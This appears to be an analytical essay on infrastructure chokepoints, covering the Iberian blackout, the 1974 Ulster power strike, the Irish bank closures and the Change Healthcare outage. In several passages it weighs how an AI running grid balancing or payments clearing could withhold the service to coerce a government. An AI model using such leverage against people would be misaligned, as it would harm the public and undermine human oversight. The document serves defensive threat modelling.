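How much of the balancing an AI could withhold depends on what operators let it do. Machine learning is a common tool for forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. If the forecasts stopped arriving, an operator could keep the power on by using cruder ones and holding more reserve, which would cost money. Operators depend somewhat more on software that recommends what to switch, because staff who have followed good advice for years may find it hard to do without. An AI could stop the balancing by stopping work only if it directly switched equipment or set the output of power stations.

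None of the causes in the panel's published summaries involves AI. The fastest machines involved were protection relays, which disconnect a plant when the voltage crosses a fixed threshold. People switched the reactors by hand and decided which areas to restart and in what order. We can't infer from one accident in Spain how far control rooms elsewhere have moved towards direct control by AI, but in this case people could still run the grid when most of the automation had failed.

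The final stage of the Iberian blackout, from the first transformer trip to the loss of the last link with France, took 27 seconds, too fast for people to switch shunt reactors manually. The panel therefore wants generators to respond to voltage automatically wherever possible. It also suggests that operators explore centralised or regional voltage control, detect swings automatically, and use load shedding that adapts to conditions.

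Ordinary control software can do all of these things, and the case for them is strong, but each one takes a decision away from a person who used to practise making it. Suppose an operator later hands regional voltage control to an AI because it performs better than the ordinary software. Whether this gives the AI any leverage depends on what happens in the first minute after it stops. The AI has about as much leverage as a good forecaster if fixed rules take over and staff can then run the region by hand, but much more if nobody has run it by hand for ten years.

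### What lasting leverage would take

A government threatened with one day without electricity can look up roughly what that would cost. It might make a small concession, but it would be unlikely to give up anything important, especially since the coercer could threaten it again. To get more, a coercer would have to prolong or repeat the harm.

Cuba shows that a blackout can cover a whole country and last for days without any coercer. In October 2024 a single large power station failed and the whole country lost power, in an outage that lasted from the 18th to the 22nd. Cuba had been short of fuel, and earlier that year it had lacked spare parts. Further outages followed in December and again in 2025. Spain's engineers mainly had to reconnect the grid in the right order, because they had working power stations and help from neighbouring countries, while Cuba had too little working generation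 to reconnect.

A healthy grid could be in a similar position if its restart depended on whoever had stopped it. In April 2025 the operator still had the power stations, substations and staff available, and nobody who controlled them wanted the power to stay off. Deliberate withholding removes that advantage, which is why the Northern Ireland strike of May 1974 is a harder test. With AI, the danger is greatest where the same system balances the grid, runs the stations that would restart it, and has replaced the people who knew how to restart it. A country in that position might have a substitution time of weeks.

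Neighbouring grids matter for the same reason. Spain had power from France within ten minutes because the disturbance had barely affected the French grid. If one model lineage had run the control rooms on both sides of the Pyrenees and withheld its services, France might have been unable to help, and Spain would have had to restart its grid from its own power stations, as Portugal did.

Spain's regulator, the CNMC, was still determining who was responsible for the blackout more than nineteen months later. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to notify the companies. It had opened only three cases for very serious infringements, against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the power company Iberdrola and the nuclear operator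 ANAT.

An AI could perhaps hide behind confusion like that if it only wanted to do damage, but not if it wanted to make a credible demand. It would then have to show that it had caused the blackout and could cause another, which would reveal to the engineers which system to disconnect. The threat would work only if the engineers thought losing that system would be worse than the risk of keeping it connected.

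Defenders also learn from each blackout. After this one, Portugal's government decided to keep the black-start capability of its Tapada do Outeiro power station until at least 2030 and to add it at two or more other sites. Spain ran more gas plants in the following days to steady the voltage, and Red Eléctrica planned to start using the voltage control that renewable plants had long been required to be able to provide. A coercer who causes a blackout as a demonstration may therefore have a weaker threat a year later, though not necessarily within days.

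Practice would probably help sooner than new equipment. The panel recommends that operators test black starts, preferably every three years, and again after any major event. While the rest of the grid is still running, a test can reveal that a power station won't start, and it helps staff remember the procedure.

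## The Northern Ireland strike of May 1974

The people who could restore the power in Spain and Portugal were trying to do so. But in May 1974, many power station workers in Northern Ireland were holding down output until their demands were met, and two weeks later they had most of what they wanted.

Most Protestants in Northern Ireland were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who hoped for a united Ireland. On 1 January 1974 politicians from both sides took office together in a new regional government, the Executive. The Sunningdale Agreement, signed the month before, promised a Council of Ireland, in which Northern Ireland and the Republic would deal with matters of common interest. Many unionists saw the council as a step towards a united Ireland. History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* reports that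 in the British general election that February, unionists opposed to the agreement won 51% of the Northern Irish vote and unionists in favour won 13%.

The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) was a handful of loyalists, as the more militant unionists called themselves. They told Merlyn Rees, who soon became the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, that they would bring the province to a halt unless the Executive and the agreement were scrapped. They also wanted new elections to the Assembly, the regional parliament. They had just watched British miners cut electricity supplies so far that industry was reduced to a three-day week (Anderson 1994, *Fourteen May Days*).

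### How the strikers cut the supply

On 14 May the Assembly voted down a motion against Sunningdale by 44 to 28, and the UWC announced a strike for the next day. During the debate the loyalist politician Ernest Baird said the power workers would first cut output from 725 megawatts to about 400, or 55% of normal. He said homes, farms, hospitals and drainage used about two-thirds of the electricity, and that any hardship would therefore be the fault of John Hume, the minister of commerce, who could decide where the rest went.

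Baird's arithmetic is wrong. Two-thirds of 725 is 483, so 400 megawatts would have left those users short even if every factory had closed. Hume also couldn't decide where the electricity went. The Department of Commerce's *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), an internal review written that July, points out that farms were scattered across the country, so supplying them meant keeping the whole distribution system live. Everyone got rotating power cuts instead.

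Output was down to 60% by lunchtime on the first day. By 19 May the stations were supplying about half of what the province needed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Northern Ireland facing chaos*. Melaugh's day-by-day chronology, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, puts output on 20 May at about a third of normal, while the Department of Commerce puts it at about 40%. On 22 May Rees told the House of Commons that it was "about 30 per cent. plus" (Hansard, 1974). People outside Belfast were now without electricity for more than half the day.

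At midnight that night, the last manual workers walked out of Ballylumford, the biggest power station, which was generating most of the remaining electricity. A total blackout was approaching when the strike ended.

The best measure of the share the strikers controlled is how much they could switch off, which was at least 60% within about a week and nearly everything by the end. They gained some of this control by threatening to close one station if staff worked at another. According to Phoenix, in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, about 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh, near Derry, were still reporting for work on 21 May, and most of those who did were Catholic. The Northern Ireland Executive's *Minutes of Executive Meeting* (1974) for that day record a warning to Hume that Ballylumford would close completely if they worked.

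The strikers had broad control within electricity, so the strike doesn't show whether a provider with a small share of a function can coerce anyone. It is still relevant to whether control of electricity is enough without control of much else.

### Why the government did not take over the power stations

If manual workers went on strike, the government planned to have troops do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in the power stations while the technical staff in middle management kept working. The Army got the soldiers ready to move at 48 hours' notice, instead of the seven days in the plan. But when newspapers and politicians began to discuss the idea, middle managers at the Belfast stations and Ballylumford signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops came in.

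Ministers then had to ask whether soldiers could run the power stations with only the most senior managers to direct them. The electricity service's chairman and engineering director advised that they could not. Even if the soldiers had kept the stations going, they would have had to distribute the power through lines that were very easy to sabotage. The Department of Commerce believed that the Army, though ready to go in if ordered, gave the same advice. According to Melaugh, members of the Executive heard as early as 18 May that the Army could not run the stations by itself.

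Harold Wilson, the prime minister, asked whether a nuclear submarine could supply Belfast with electricity. The Ministry of Defence replied that vessels could be ready to leave within 48 hours but that a submarine's power was incompatible with the grid (Melaugh, *New Year Releases 2005*, citing state papers). On 23 May ministers discussed an estimate that the government might need 30,000 troops, according to the Northern Ireland Executive's minutes.

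After the strike the Army looked into training soldiers for every vital job in the electricity system. Its preliminary view was that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough.

Aveyard (2015), in *‘We couldn't do a Prague’*, reviews historians' disagreement about whether the government could have done more. Paul Bew finds it very hard to think of a military strategy that would have broken the strike without serious loss of life. Henry Patterson argues that the government did not want to confront the strikers, but accepts that the Army, already fighting the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had advised against opening a second front. The government was certainly feeble about the roads, where troops at first did not try to remove the strikers' barricades. The case against sending soldiers into the power stations looks much stronger, because the people who knew the machinery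 advised against it.

### The case for the chokepoint claim

On the first morning of the UWC's general strike, the overwhelming majority of workers turned up for work, including a very large number at the Belfast shipyard where Harry Murray, one of the UWC's leaders, was a shop steward. Anderson writes that the UWC succeeded only in the power stations, and that workers sent home because there was no power were locked out rather than on strike.

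Hume took much the same view during the strike, telling the Assembly on 21 May that electricity was the key to the whole situation. He said industry in Belfast had almost completely stopped, mainly for lack of power, but added that intimidation was keeping willing workers at home (Hume 1974, in *Workers' Council Strike*).

Electricity also fits the definition of a chokepoint. Water and sewage pumping was critical by the end of the second week because many pumping stations had no standby generator. The only substitute workforce the Army could imagine would not have been ready for two years. The tolerance time would probably have been shorter in winter, since the Department of Commerce thought mild weather and long evenings had spared households the worst.

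The strike's target gave way. On 22 May the Executive agreed to postpone parts of the Sunningdale Agreement until 1977 and to shrink the Council of Ireland. The UWC rejected the offer, and the walkout at Ballylumford followed that night. On 28 May Brian Faulkner, the Executive's unionist leader, wanted Rees to appoint a mediator to negotiate with the strikers. Rees refused, and Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned, which ended power-sharing. The UWC called off the strike the next day.

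On this reading, a few men who controlled one function brought down a government that had a parliamentary majority and the support of the British Army.

### Roadblocks, fear and sympathy

The strikers had much more than electricity, which counts against this reading. Billy Kelly, the power workers' leader, had considered using electricity as his sole weapon but was unwilling to go ahead without full backing. Murray thought oil mattered more. Andy Tyrie, who commanded the Ulster Defence Association, a loyalist paramilitary group with perhaps 6,000 members, did not believe that cutting off electricity would be enough to bring down the Executive. Their doubts about relying on electricity alone are more credible because they had every reason to be optimistic about their own plan.

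Paramilitaries enforced much of the strike in its first few days. At the shipyard, rumours spread that any cars left in the car park after a certain time would be burned. In the port of Larne, men with clubs made sure shops closed, and a barricade sealed off the harbour. Larne also lay on the approach to the Ballylumford power station, so the paramilitaries there could have reduced the electricity supply without the power workers' help.

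It is often impossible to tell what closed a particular factory. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* lists the Sirocco engineering works among the factories that shut on the first day for lack of power. But Anderson describes Sirocco working that morning until Bob Pagels of the UWC walked between the machines in a coat and sunglasses, shaking his fist. Large numbers of workers then left. Both accounts may be true.

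Many people were not frightened at all. When the leader of Britain's trade unions led a march back to work on 21 May, only about 200 people joined him. Industrialists and churchmen urged Rees to negotiate. After the strike he told the Commons that the UWC had much support in large sections of the Protestant community, as Hansard records, although he had earlier stressed how many people wanted to get back to normal. (Wilson helped the strikers with a television broadcast about people who "spend their lives sponging on Westminster". Some Protestants wore small sponges in their lapels the next day.)

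In the summary for *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, Melaugh puts the alienation of Protestants first among the causes, because it made so many of them willing to support or at least tolerate the strike. He names control of power, gas and petrol as another key factor, and also blames the shambolic response from London.

Other loyalist strikes provide a rough comparison. One in February 1973 led to five deaths, and CAIN's *Abstract of Important Events* notes that the violence reduced Protestant support for the strike. In 1977 another loyalist group tried the 1974 strategy again and failed. The power workers did not join that strike, but much of the unionist leadership also opposed it, so its failure fits either explanation.

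The two explanations overlap, because electricity was hard to replace partly as a result of the strikers' influence outside the power stations. The government set aside up to £100,000 for generators, and reliable ones were for sale in England, but transport difficulties kept them there. The middle managers whose refusal wrecked the troop plan did not necessarily support the strike. Melaugh lists managers and power station technicians among the groups that opposed it in its first week. The middle managers may have been afraid, or unwilling to work beside soldiers against their own neighbours, but the Department of Commerce says only that they had "various reasons".

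Popular support and intimidation thus lengthened the substitution time. If the UWC had controlled the same manual jobs without them, the technical staff might have been willing to train soldiers. The need for electricity explains why the government could not wait, but it doesn't by itself explain why the government could not find replacement workers. The strike is therefore good evidence that one function can supply most of the pressure in successful coercion, but weaker evidence that control of one function is sufficient.

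### Turning the supply up and down

Reducing supply in steps, or graded withholding, let the strikers keep further threats in reserve, whereas a total blackout on the first day would have left them with none. With supply at 60% they could still threaten to cut it to 40%, and at 40% they could threaten to close Ballylumford. They could also withdraw a threat before carrying it out. On 18 May the UWC called an all-out stoppage for midnight the next day, and on 19 May it withdrew the call.

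Partial supply also made it easier for the UWC to shift blame. It claimed throughout that homes and farms would have enough electricity if the government ordered industry to close, and it offered to keep output at 60% on that condition. Some historians think Rees missed a chance by refusing, but Aveyard replies that accepting would have given loyalists a substantial role in running the economy. Anderson writes that by the end, a large proportion of Protestants blamed the Executive for the damage.

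The strikers could be more selective with petrol, because a tanker can go to one filling station and not another. The UWC issued permits to people it considered essential, who came to its headquarters to ask for them. The Department of Commerce thought that this queue did more than anything else to establish the UWC's authority. When the department proposed to take over petrol distribution, some officials objected that "the UWC were doing a good job".

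But the strikers understood the economy less well than they supposed. They treated doctors as essential but forgot the ancillary workers hospitals also need to function. They let farmers have fuel but made no provision for manufacturing animal feed. The pumping stations were failing whether or not the UWC intended it. A coercer who wants to do only moderate harm has to know which services depend on which others.

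Replacing one service could also provoke the strikers to withdraw others. On 27 May the Army seized 21 petrol stations and two oil depots to supply essential users. The UWC answered that the Army could now deliver the bread and milk as well, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight. Workers at Belfast's gas plant stopped producing for consumers.

Even so, the strikers' promise to end the strike remained believable. Senior managers had persuaded the staff at Ballylumford to run the machinery down in an orderly way, which avoided damage, and people began returning to work the day after Faulkner resigned.

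### A demand that London could grant

The British government refused throughout the strike to negotiate with the UWC on constitutional matters. It did not need to negotiate, because the Executive could fall without any minister in London signing anything. On 27 May Rees wrote to Wilson that the most desirable outcome now was for the Executive to go of its own accord. London could then govern Northern Ireland directly, as it had from March 1972 until the Executive took office.

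This makes the strike less impressive as coercion than it first appears. William Whitelaw, Rees's Conservative predecessor but one, believed that Wilson and Rees were never as committed to the settlement as he had been. Rees said he had tried for three months to sustain it. Either way, the members of the Executive lost more by giving in than any other politicians did, and they did not command the Army.

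The strikers were less successful with their demand for new Assembly elections, which needed a positive decision from London. The government instead suspended the Assembly on 30 May. The strikers of 1977 set themselves a harder task from the start because they demanded a return to majority rule and tougher action against the IRA, neither of which London could have granted just by letting others resign.

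## Clearing payments: the Irish bank closure of 1970 and Change Healthcare in 2024

In 1970 a pay dispute closed the main banks in the Republic of Ireland for more than six months. People went on shopping, paying wages and drinking in pubs, and the government stayed in office. Four years later, loyalist strikers in Northern Ireland cut the power and brought down the government there in a fortnight. The contrast casts doubt on the idea that payments clearing is as obvious a chokepoint as grid balancing.

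### How banks clear and settle payments

Once clearing has established what banks owe one another, they settle by paying it. Suppose that in one day bank A's customers pay bank B's customers £100, B's customers pay bank C's customers £90, and C's customers pay A's customers £80. The banks could make three payments worth £270 in total. If they clear first, netting the payments against one another, A owes £100 and is due £80, so it owes £20 overall, while B and C are each due £10. A pays £10 to each of the others, usually by moving money between accounts at the central bank, and this £20 settles all £270 of payments.

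Banks often settle very large payments one at a time instead, so that nobody has to wait until evening for a huge sum. This creates a different danger, because a fault at one bank can leave another short of money. Suppose B has paid C its £90 and C has paid A its £80 when a fault stops A from sending anything. A can't pass on the £80 it received, and B, which has no fault of its own, is £90 down when it expected to finish the day £10 up.

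If clearing stops altogether, customers can still write cheques to one another, but a cheque that no bank will process is only a promise to pay, so whoever accepts it is making a loan.

### Six months of uncleared cheques

The Irish banks that closed, the Associated Banks, had 640 branches and about 60% of the country's bank deposits (Krueger 2018, *Money and Credit*). They were also the main clearing banks, so cheque clearing stopped when they closed.

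The dispute was partly a strike and partly a lockout. In February 1970 the staff began working to rule after the banks refused them the kind of pay rise other workers were getting. *The Post-War Era*, a history by the staff's own union, the Financial Services Union, says the banks responded by cutting salaries by 25% and hiring temporary workers. When the clearing departments fell behind, the banks suspended the staff there, and on 30 April the banks closed. They reopened on 17 November but took until the following February to work through the backlog.

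In the classic account, *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978), the economist Antoin Murphy found that the closure put more than 80% of the money supply, counting both cash and bank deposits, out of reach. People instead wrote cheques on the closed banks, and others accepted them. Normally a bank refuses a cheque if the account behind it is empty, but during the closure people wrote cheques against uncleared cheques they had received, or against their own judgement of how much they could repay.

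Norman and Zimmerman (2016), in *The cheque republic*, used the Bank of England's archive to study the closure. They report an estimate that ten million cheques, worth more than £3,000 million, changed hands without clearing. The average cheque was thus worth more than £300, while a schoolteacher cashing a monthly salary cheque in a Dublin department store might get £45, so much of the value must have been in business cheques rather than household ones.

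Cheques also kept cash circulating. Most factories paid wages in banknotes, which workers spent in shops and pubs. Normally shopkeepers deposited this cash at the bank, and factories withdrew it for the next week's wages. With the banks closed, shopkeepers accumulated cash that might be stolen, while factories had none. So factory cashiers exchanged cheques for the shops' cash and used it to pay wages.

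### Why people accepted the cheques

Murphy's explanation, quoted in Common Dreams (2015), was that people had a "vast pool of information" about each other's creditworthiness. The article adds that Ireland's 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops served as substitute banks. Norman and Zimmerman quote a publican near Dublin who was holding cheques for thousands of pounds and wasn't worried. He dealt only with his regulars, and none of his customers' cheques had bounced during the three-month bank closure of 1966.

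Personal knowledge of customers can't fully explain why businesses cashed cheques. Staff at the department store cashed them for people who were mostly strangers, and one employee admitted that they had to improvise.

Some banks also stayed open. Krueger reports that about 40% of the firms in a Central Bank of Ireland survey had opened accounts elsewhere before or during the closure, and deposits at the smaller commercial banks rose by 70%. Some businesses used banks in Northern Ireland or Britain. Irish and British pounds had the same value, and British notes circulating in the Republic rose from about £5 million to about £40 million, equal to a quarter of the Irish currency in circulation.

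These banks could not have replaced the closed ones, because they had few branches outside Dublin. The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970*, a report from the third week, describes their staff working until eight in the evening and "taking a tough line" on new accounts. The banks also generally refused cheques drawn on the closed banks, so a customer whose savings were in a closed bank couldn't move them. Krueger, citing the government's inquiry into the dispute, notes that the trade unions would not have accepted the open banks competing aggressively for customers. Much as in the Ulster power stations, possible replacements had to consider how other workers would react.

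The publicans did not have that problem, since nobody thought of them as a rival bank. A regulator calculating market shares in April 1970 would have attributed nearly all cheque clearing to the Associated Banks and none to the pubs. The share formula allows for other providers to expand, but here most of the replacement capacity came from people who had not been providers. Calculating a coercer's leverage from market shares alone will therefore overstate it wherever customers can improvise substitutes like this.

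### What the closure cost

Economists disagree about how well Ireland coped, and even about what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman say he saw no evidence of damage to retail sales in 1970. Krueger says he found significant falls in two months out of seven. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, say he found sales significantly lower during the Irish bank strikes than they would otherwise have been. These summaries may not all contradict one another, but the first alone makes the effect on sales look too mild.

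Other evidence from 1970 is mixed. Fewer than 10% of manufacturers in the central bank's survey had to cut imports because of payment problems, and the main industry association knew of no firm that had stopped production. But 60% of firms had to reassign staff to arrange payments. One builder with ten employees said he would have been hiring thirty, and that he spent Wednesday to Friday running around to find the wages. Property sales stalled because the deeds were in bank vaults. Ireland also had a long cement strike that year. When a deputy asked what the bank dispute had cost, the finance minister replied that nobody could isolate its effects, according to the parliamentary record, Oireachtas' *Bank Dispute* (1970).

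Horgan and colleagues avoid some of this by studying the 1966 closure, for which they found two official or expert forecasts made shortly beforehand. That dispute shut 829 of the country's 836 commercial bank branches for three months. The forecasts were for economic growth of 3.5% and 3.8% in 1966, but the economy grew by 0.8%. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in the first month. Farmers suffered badly because buyers at livestock markets needed cash, and one cattle market in Tipperary recorded no sales.

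The two forecasts can't show that the bank closure caused the whole shortfall. A British seamen's strike overlapped with about half of it, for example, though Irish exports still did better than forecast. But the timing fits, since output fell in the quarter when the banks closed and recovered in the next. Horgan and colleagues conclude that having "survived" is a low standard for an economy that had been doing so well.

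The closures were probably expensive, but for a coercer it also matters how soon the losses are felt. Losing nearly 3% of a year's output is serious, but a government can tolerate it for weeks while it waits for the other side to give in, which it can't do when sewage service stops.

### How long credit could replace clearing

Krueger argues that the improvised system could not have lasted much longer. His argument starts with what each shop or household needs on the day the banks reopen, which is enough good money to cover the cheques it has written. In symbols:

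(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W.

Here R is the value of the cheques it has received, f is the fraction of them that will bounce, and W is the value of the cheques it has written. D is its frozen bank deposit, C is its cash, and O is the overdraft the bank will allow.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a shop receives £1,000 in cheques each month and writes £1,000 in cheques to its suppliers. If 5% of the cheques it receives are worthless, it is £50 short after one month and £300 short after six. After two years it would be £1,200 short, but its deposit and overdraft limit would be the same as when the banks closed, so a careful shopkeeper would eventually stop taking cheques.

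Each shop could also protect itself by writing fewer cheques than it accepts. Not everyone can do this at once, because every cheque one person writes is one that another receives. If everyone tries, spending falls, people receive less than they expected, and they cut their spending again.

Ireland seems to have been heading that way by the autumn. In the central bank's survey, some 60% of retailers said that if the closure had lasted substantially longer, they would have kept accepting cheques only for a limited time or were unsure to what extent they would have done so. In the 1966 closure, some traders had reached that point within six weeks, and a Dublin department store was restricting credit to its safest customers. People may have coped for longer in 1970 because they had already been through one closure.

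The way the closure ended also made the system look safer than it was. When the banks reopened, they let many customers overdraw to cover the cheques they had written. Their lending to the private sector rose by about 21% between February 1970 and April 1971. The central bank thought they had little choice, since refusing would have disrupted the economy. Even so, bad debts were higher than usual, and police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, about ten times the normal number.

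On this evidence, the tolerance time for retail clearing in Ireland was probably somewhat more than six months. But that estimate applies to a country where people used paper, knew their neighbours and expected solvent banks to reopen. Norman and Zimmerman doubt that anyone would accept cheques so readily in a country on the brink of a financial crisis, where the banks might be bust.

### What the bank staff obtained

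The staff got a pay rise. In July 1970, a deputy told parliament that they had been offered 17% and that he understood about 90% had voted against it (Oireachtas, 1970). According to the union's history, craft and construction workers had won 20%, and the bank staff's eventual terms "mirrored other negotiated settlements of the time". After six months, the staff seem to have got roughly the going rate, which may have been only a few points above the offer they had rejected.

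The bank employees' demands were modest, but the closure still took half a year to win them. One reason is that their employers could wait, because the banks' profits fell but did not collapse. Another is that the harm fell mostly on customers who had found a way around it, so they did not force the government to act. The finance minister said in June that no law required the banks to stay open and that his department had not known about the closure in advance (Oireachtas, *Banks' Closure*, 1970).

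The bank staff had nearly broad control, since their dispute stopped the main clearing system and most of the country's bank branches. This control gave them little leverage because customers could use substitutes outside the banking system for long enough. Even controlling most of the obvious providers may therefore not be enough to coerce people.

### When a large bank cannot pay

Banks settling among themselves have much less time than a publican who can keep a cheque until November, because a bank that relied on an incoming payment to make its own payments may need the money that afternoon.

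*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examines this danger in the network American banks use to make large payments to one another. Its "pre-mortem" method assumes that an attack on one bank has succeeded and traces the effects on the others, so it estimates the damage from an attack but not its likelihood.

In the model by Eisenbach and colleagues, the attacked bank stops sending payments, which leaves other banks with less in reserve than they normally hold, like bank B in the example above. They estimate that if any one of the five most active banks is impaired, the effects reach 38% of the network on average. *Cyber attack could freeze US liquidity*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes the effect as reaching more than a third of the banking system's assets.

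The banks' own reactions can make this worse. If they don't know what is happening, each has a reason to hold on to its money until things are clearer, which leaves other banks short. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* estimates that, with such hoarding, the payments banks fail to make total more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. Even interruptions at banks with less than $10 billion in assets are enough to impair a significant part of the system.

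This is much better evidence for the chokepoint claim than anything in Ireland, because one bank out of thousands can cause the disruption. But disrupting payments worth 2.5 times daily GDP would not cause losses of that size, since much of the money that banks send one another is for financial trades, and a payment that fails on Monday may go through on Tuesday. The Federal Reserve can also lend to sound banks that are short of cash, and it has strong reason to do so quickly. A coercer would therefore have to cause more disruption than the Federal Reserve's lending could relieve.

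A real fault at the largest American bank gives a partial check. On 16 November 2026, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase slowed some of its transactions. Users began reporting errors by 11:30 a.m. New York time (Hammer, 2026, *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!*). Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026) puts the recovery at about 6:30 p.m., seven hours later.

Customers of other banks noticed too. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* quotes a Chase spokesman as saying that other banks' transactions slowed only where Chase was a party to them. Zelle, an app for sending money between accounts at different banks, kept working, but payments to or from Chase customers could be late. (It was one of several American outages that week, and the government said it had no sign that they were linked or that anyone had caused them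 deliberately.)

No one has reported lasting harm from JPMorgan's seven hours of slow payments. But the fault is a weak test of the New York Fed's scenario, because the bank delayed some payments and did not stop paying altogether. The Straits Times' *JPMorgan works to fix ‘technical issue’ that triggers online banking delays* reports the bank's statement that customers still had access to their accounts and funds. The fault mostly shows that people can tolerate an afternoon of delay. International rules set a stricter standard for payment systems, which are expected to recover within two hours.

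An error at a clearing operator in November 2023 lasted longer. The Clearing House, which runs the only private American network for batches of routine payments such as wages, sent banks some instructions with the customers' names and account numbers masked, so the banks couldn't tell whose money it was. CBS News' *Customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks* reports that the Federal Reserve said on a Friday that the problem was resolved, but some customers were still missing wages the following Monday. The Federal Reserve runs a rival network, but it was of little immediate use to workers whose payment details had already been masked, because those details are harder to replace than a clearing operator.

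### Change Healthcare

A clearing house in American medicine handles insurance claims, rather than netting what banks owe each other. When a hospital treats an insured patient, it sends the insurer a claim through the clearing house, which checks the claim, puts it into the insurer's format, forwards it, and returns the insurer's answer. The hospital could in principle do all this itself, but it may deal with hundreds of insurers, and a clearing house gives it one connection instead of hundreds.

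Change Healthcare was the largest of these clearing houses. The insurer UnitedHealth Group had bought it in 2022 over the Justice Department's objections. Reuters put Change's share at about half of American medical claims. The federal health department said the company handled 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in every three patient records.

On 21 February 2024 UnitedHealth discovered that criminals had encrypted Change's systems. It disconnected the systems to keep the damage from spreading, and claims stopped going through.

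Doctors and nurses kept treating patients, but hospitals stopped receiving much of the payment for that care. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and about 94% reported financial harm. A third said the stoppage had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Among hospitals whose cash flow had suffered, nearly 60% reported an effect of $1 million a day or more. About three-quarters of hospitals reported some direct effect on patients, such as delays while insurers approved treatment.

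The association was lobbying for federal help at the time, so its members had no reason to understate their troubles. Most of this money was late rather than lost, but a delay can still ruin a small clinic that has to meet payroll. In an informal survey by the American Medical Association that spring, 55% of responding practices said owners had used personal funds to cover expenses.

How fast customers could switch depended on what they were sending. Within about a week, UnitedHealth said that more than 90% of American pharmacies had changed how they submitted claims electronically. A pharmacy's claim is simple, and many pharmacies could already connect through another company. But about two-thirds of the hospitals in the Hospital Association's survey said that switching clearing houses was difficult or very difficult.

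A hospital that switches to a new clearing house has to enrol again with its insurers, adapt its billing software and test that claims arrive intact, which can take weeks even when nobody else is switching. On 5 March the federal government told the contractors that process claims for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to speed up enrolment and be ready to accept claims on paper.

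By the share formula, the other clearing houses had to expand by 70% to handle 85% of claims. They may well have had the computing power, but they lacked the enrolments, which nobody had arranged in advance.

Change began restoring its medical claims software on 18 March, nearly four weeks after the shutdown, but did not list its clearing service as fully restored until November. The substitution time for a large hospital was therefore several weeks, whether it switched providers or waited for Change.

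### Lending until the claims moved

Many hospitals and clinics could not go several weeks without income, and most stayed open on credit. UnitedHealth offered interest-free loans from 1 March. The Hospital Association complained bitterly about the first version of the scheme, but by the end of April the company had advanced more than $6.5 billion. Medicare paid out about $3.3 billion early and had recovered 96% of it by the time it closed its early-payment programme in July.

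The 96% is what one would expect if the hospitals had been solvent all along. Insurers owed them for work they had already done, and only the system connecting hospitals and insurers was missing. Lending against debts like that is fairly safe. The Irish publicans had made much the same judgement about their regulars, based on what they had learned from serving them.

Credit can therefore substitute for clearing as long as someone is willing to lend until clearing resumes. The lender needs a rough idea of who will repay and has to expect that clearing will resume. In Ireland, people relied on what they personally knew about borrowers. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Medicare used records of past payments to work out how much to advance.

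Credit like this lengthens the tolerance time without shortening the substitution time. Hospitals that could survive two weeks without income could survive several months with loans, and by then they had somewhere else to send their claims. The central bank can likewise lend to banks when payments between them are disrupted, but it must start within hours rather than weeks.

A provider that stopped work deliberately could make this harder. UnitedHealth wanted claims processing to resume and was the largest lender. A coercive provider would lend nothing and might also refuse to release the records. If the same AI system cleared a country's payments and kept the only usable account of who owed what, other lenders would have to guess at those debts. A government might still guarantee their loans despite the risk, but it would lose money on some of them. A separate copy of the records would probably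 protect a country better than a second clearing house that nobody had enrolled with.

### The ransom

The criminals, a group known as ALPHV or BlackCat, received about $22 million in bitcoin at the start of March. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May that he had made the decision to pay.

It isn't clear that the stoppage itself gained the attackers anything. They had also copied patients' medical and personal data, and UnitedHealth said it paid to keep those data from being published. Medical claims didn't start moving again until more than two weeks after the payment, while the company rebuilt much of Change's network, and there is little sign that paying sped this up. A threat to publish records would have had force even if claims had been flowing normally, so the ransom is poor evidence that withholding a service is enough to coerce.

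UnitedHealth later said the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, roughly 140 times the $22 million ransom. A company losing money at that rate may pay without much thought about whether the criminals will keep their word.

The criminals did not keep their word. BlackCat let other criminals, called affiliates, use its software for a share of the takings. The affiliate behind this attack complained that BlackCat's leaders had kept the whole ransom, and claimed to still have the data. The leaders then shut the operation down. In April another group, RansomHub, said it had the stolen files and demanded a second payment.

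## Air traffic control in the 1981 strike and the November 2026 ground stop

A hospital could go for weeks without insurance payments if somebody lent it money, but an aircraft in flight may need air traffic control within minutes. On 13 November 2026, a fault during network maintenance made controllers' radar and radio links unreliable across much of the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours.

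Nobody made any demands in the November 2026 ground stop. In August 1981, by contrast, most US air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay, expecting flights to stop. Most flights soon resumed, and the strikers lost their jobs.

### One router in Arkansas

FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and describes the stop as a precaution. According to the agency's account in Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*, old equipment on the FAA's telecommunications network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The resulting instability spread to 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA identified two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been doing maintenance.

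Some press reports blame a new router at El Dorado, and others blame a change from copper wire to fibre. The router went in as part of that change. In KUAF's *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop* (2026), the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, explains that the FAA had to move to fibre because the telecom provider was retiring an old copper line.

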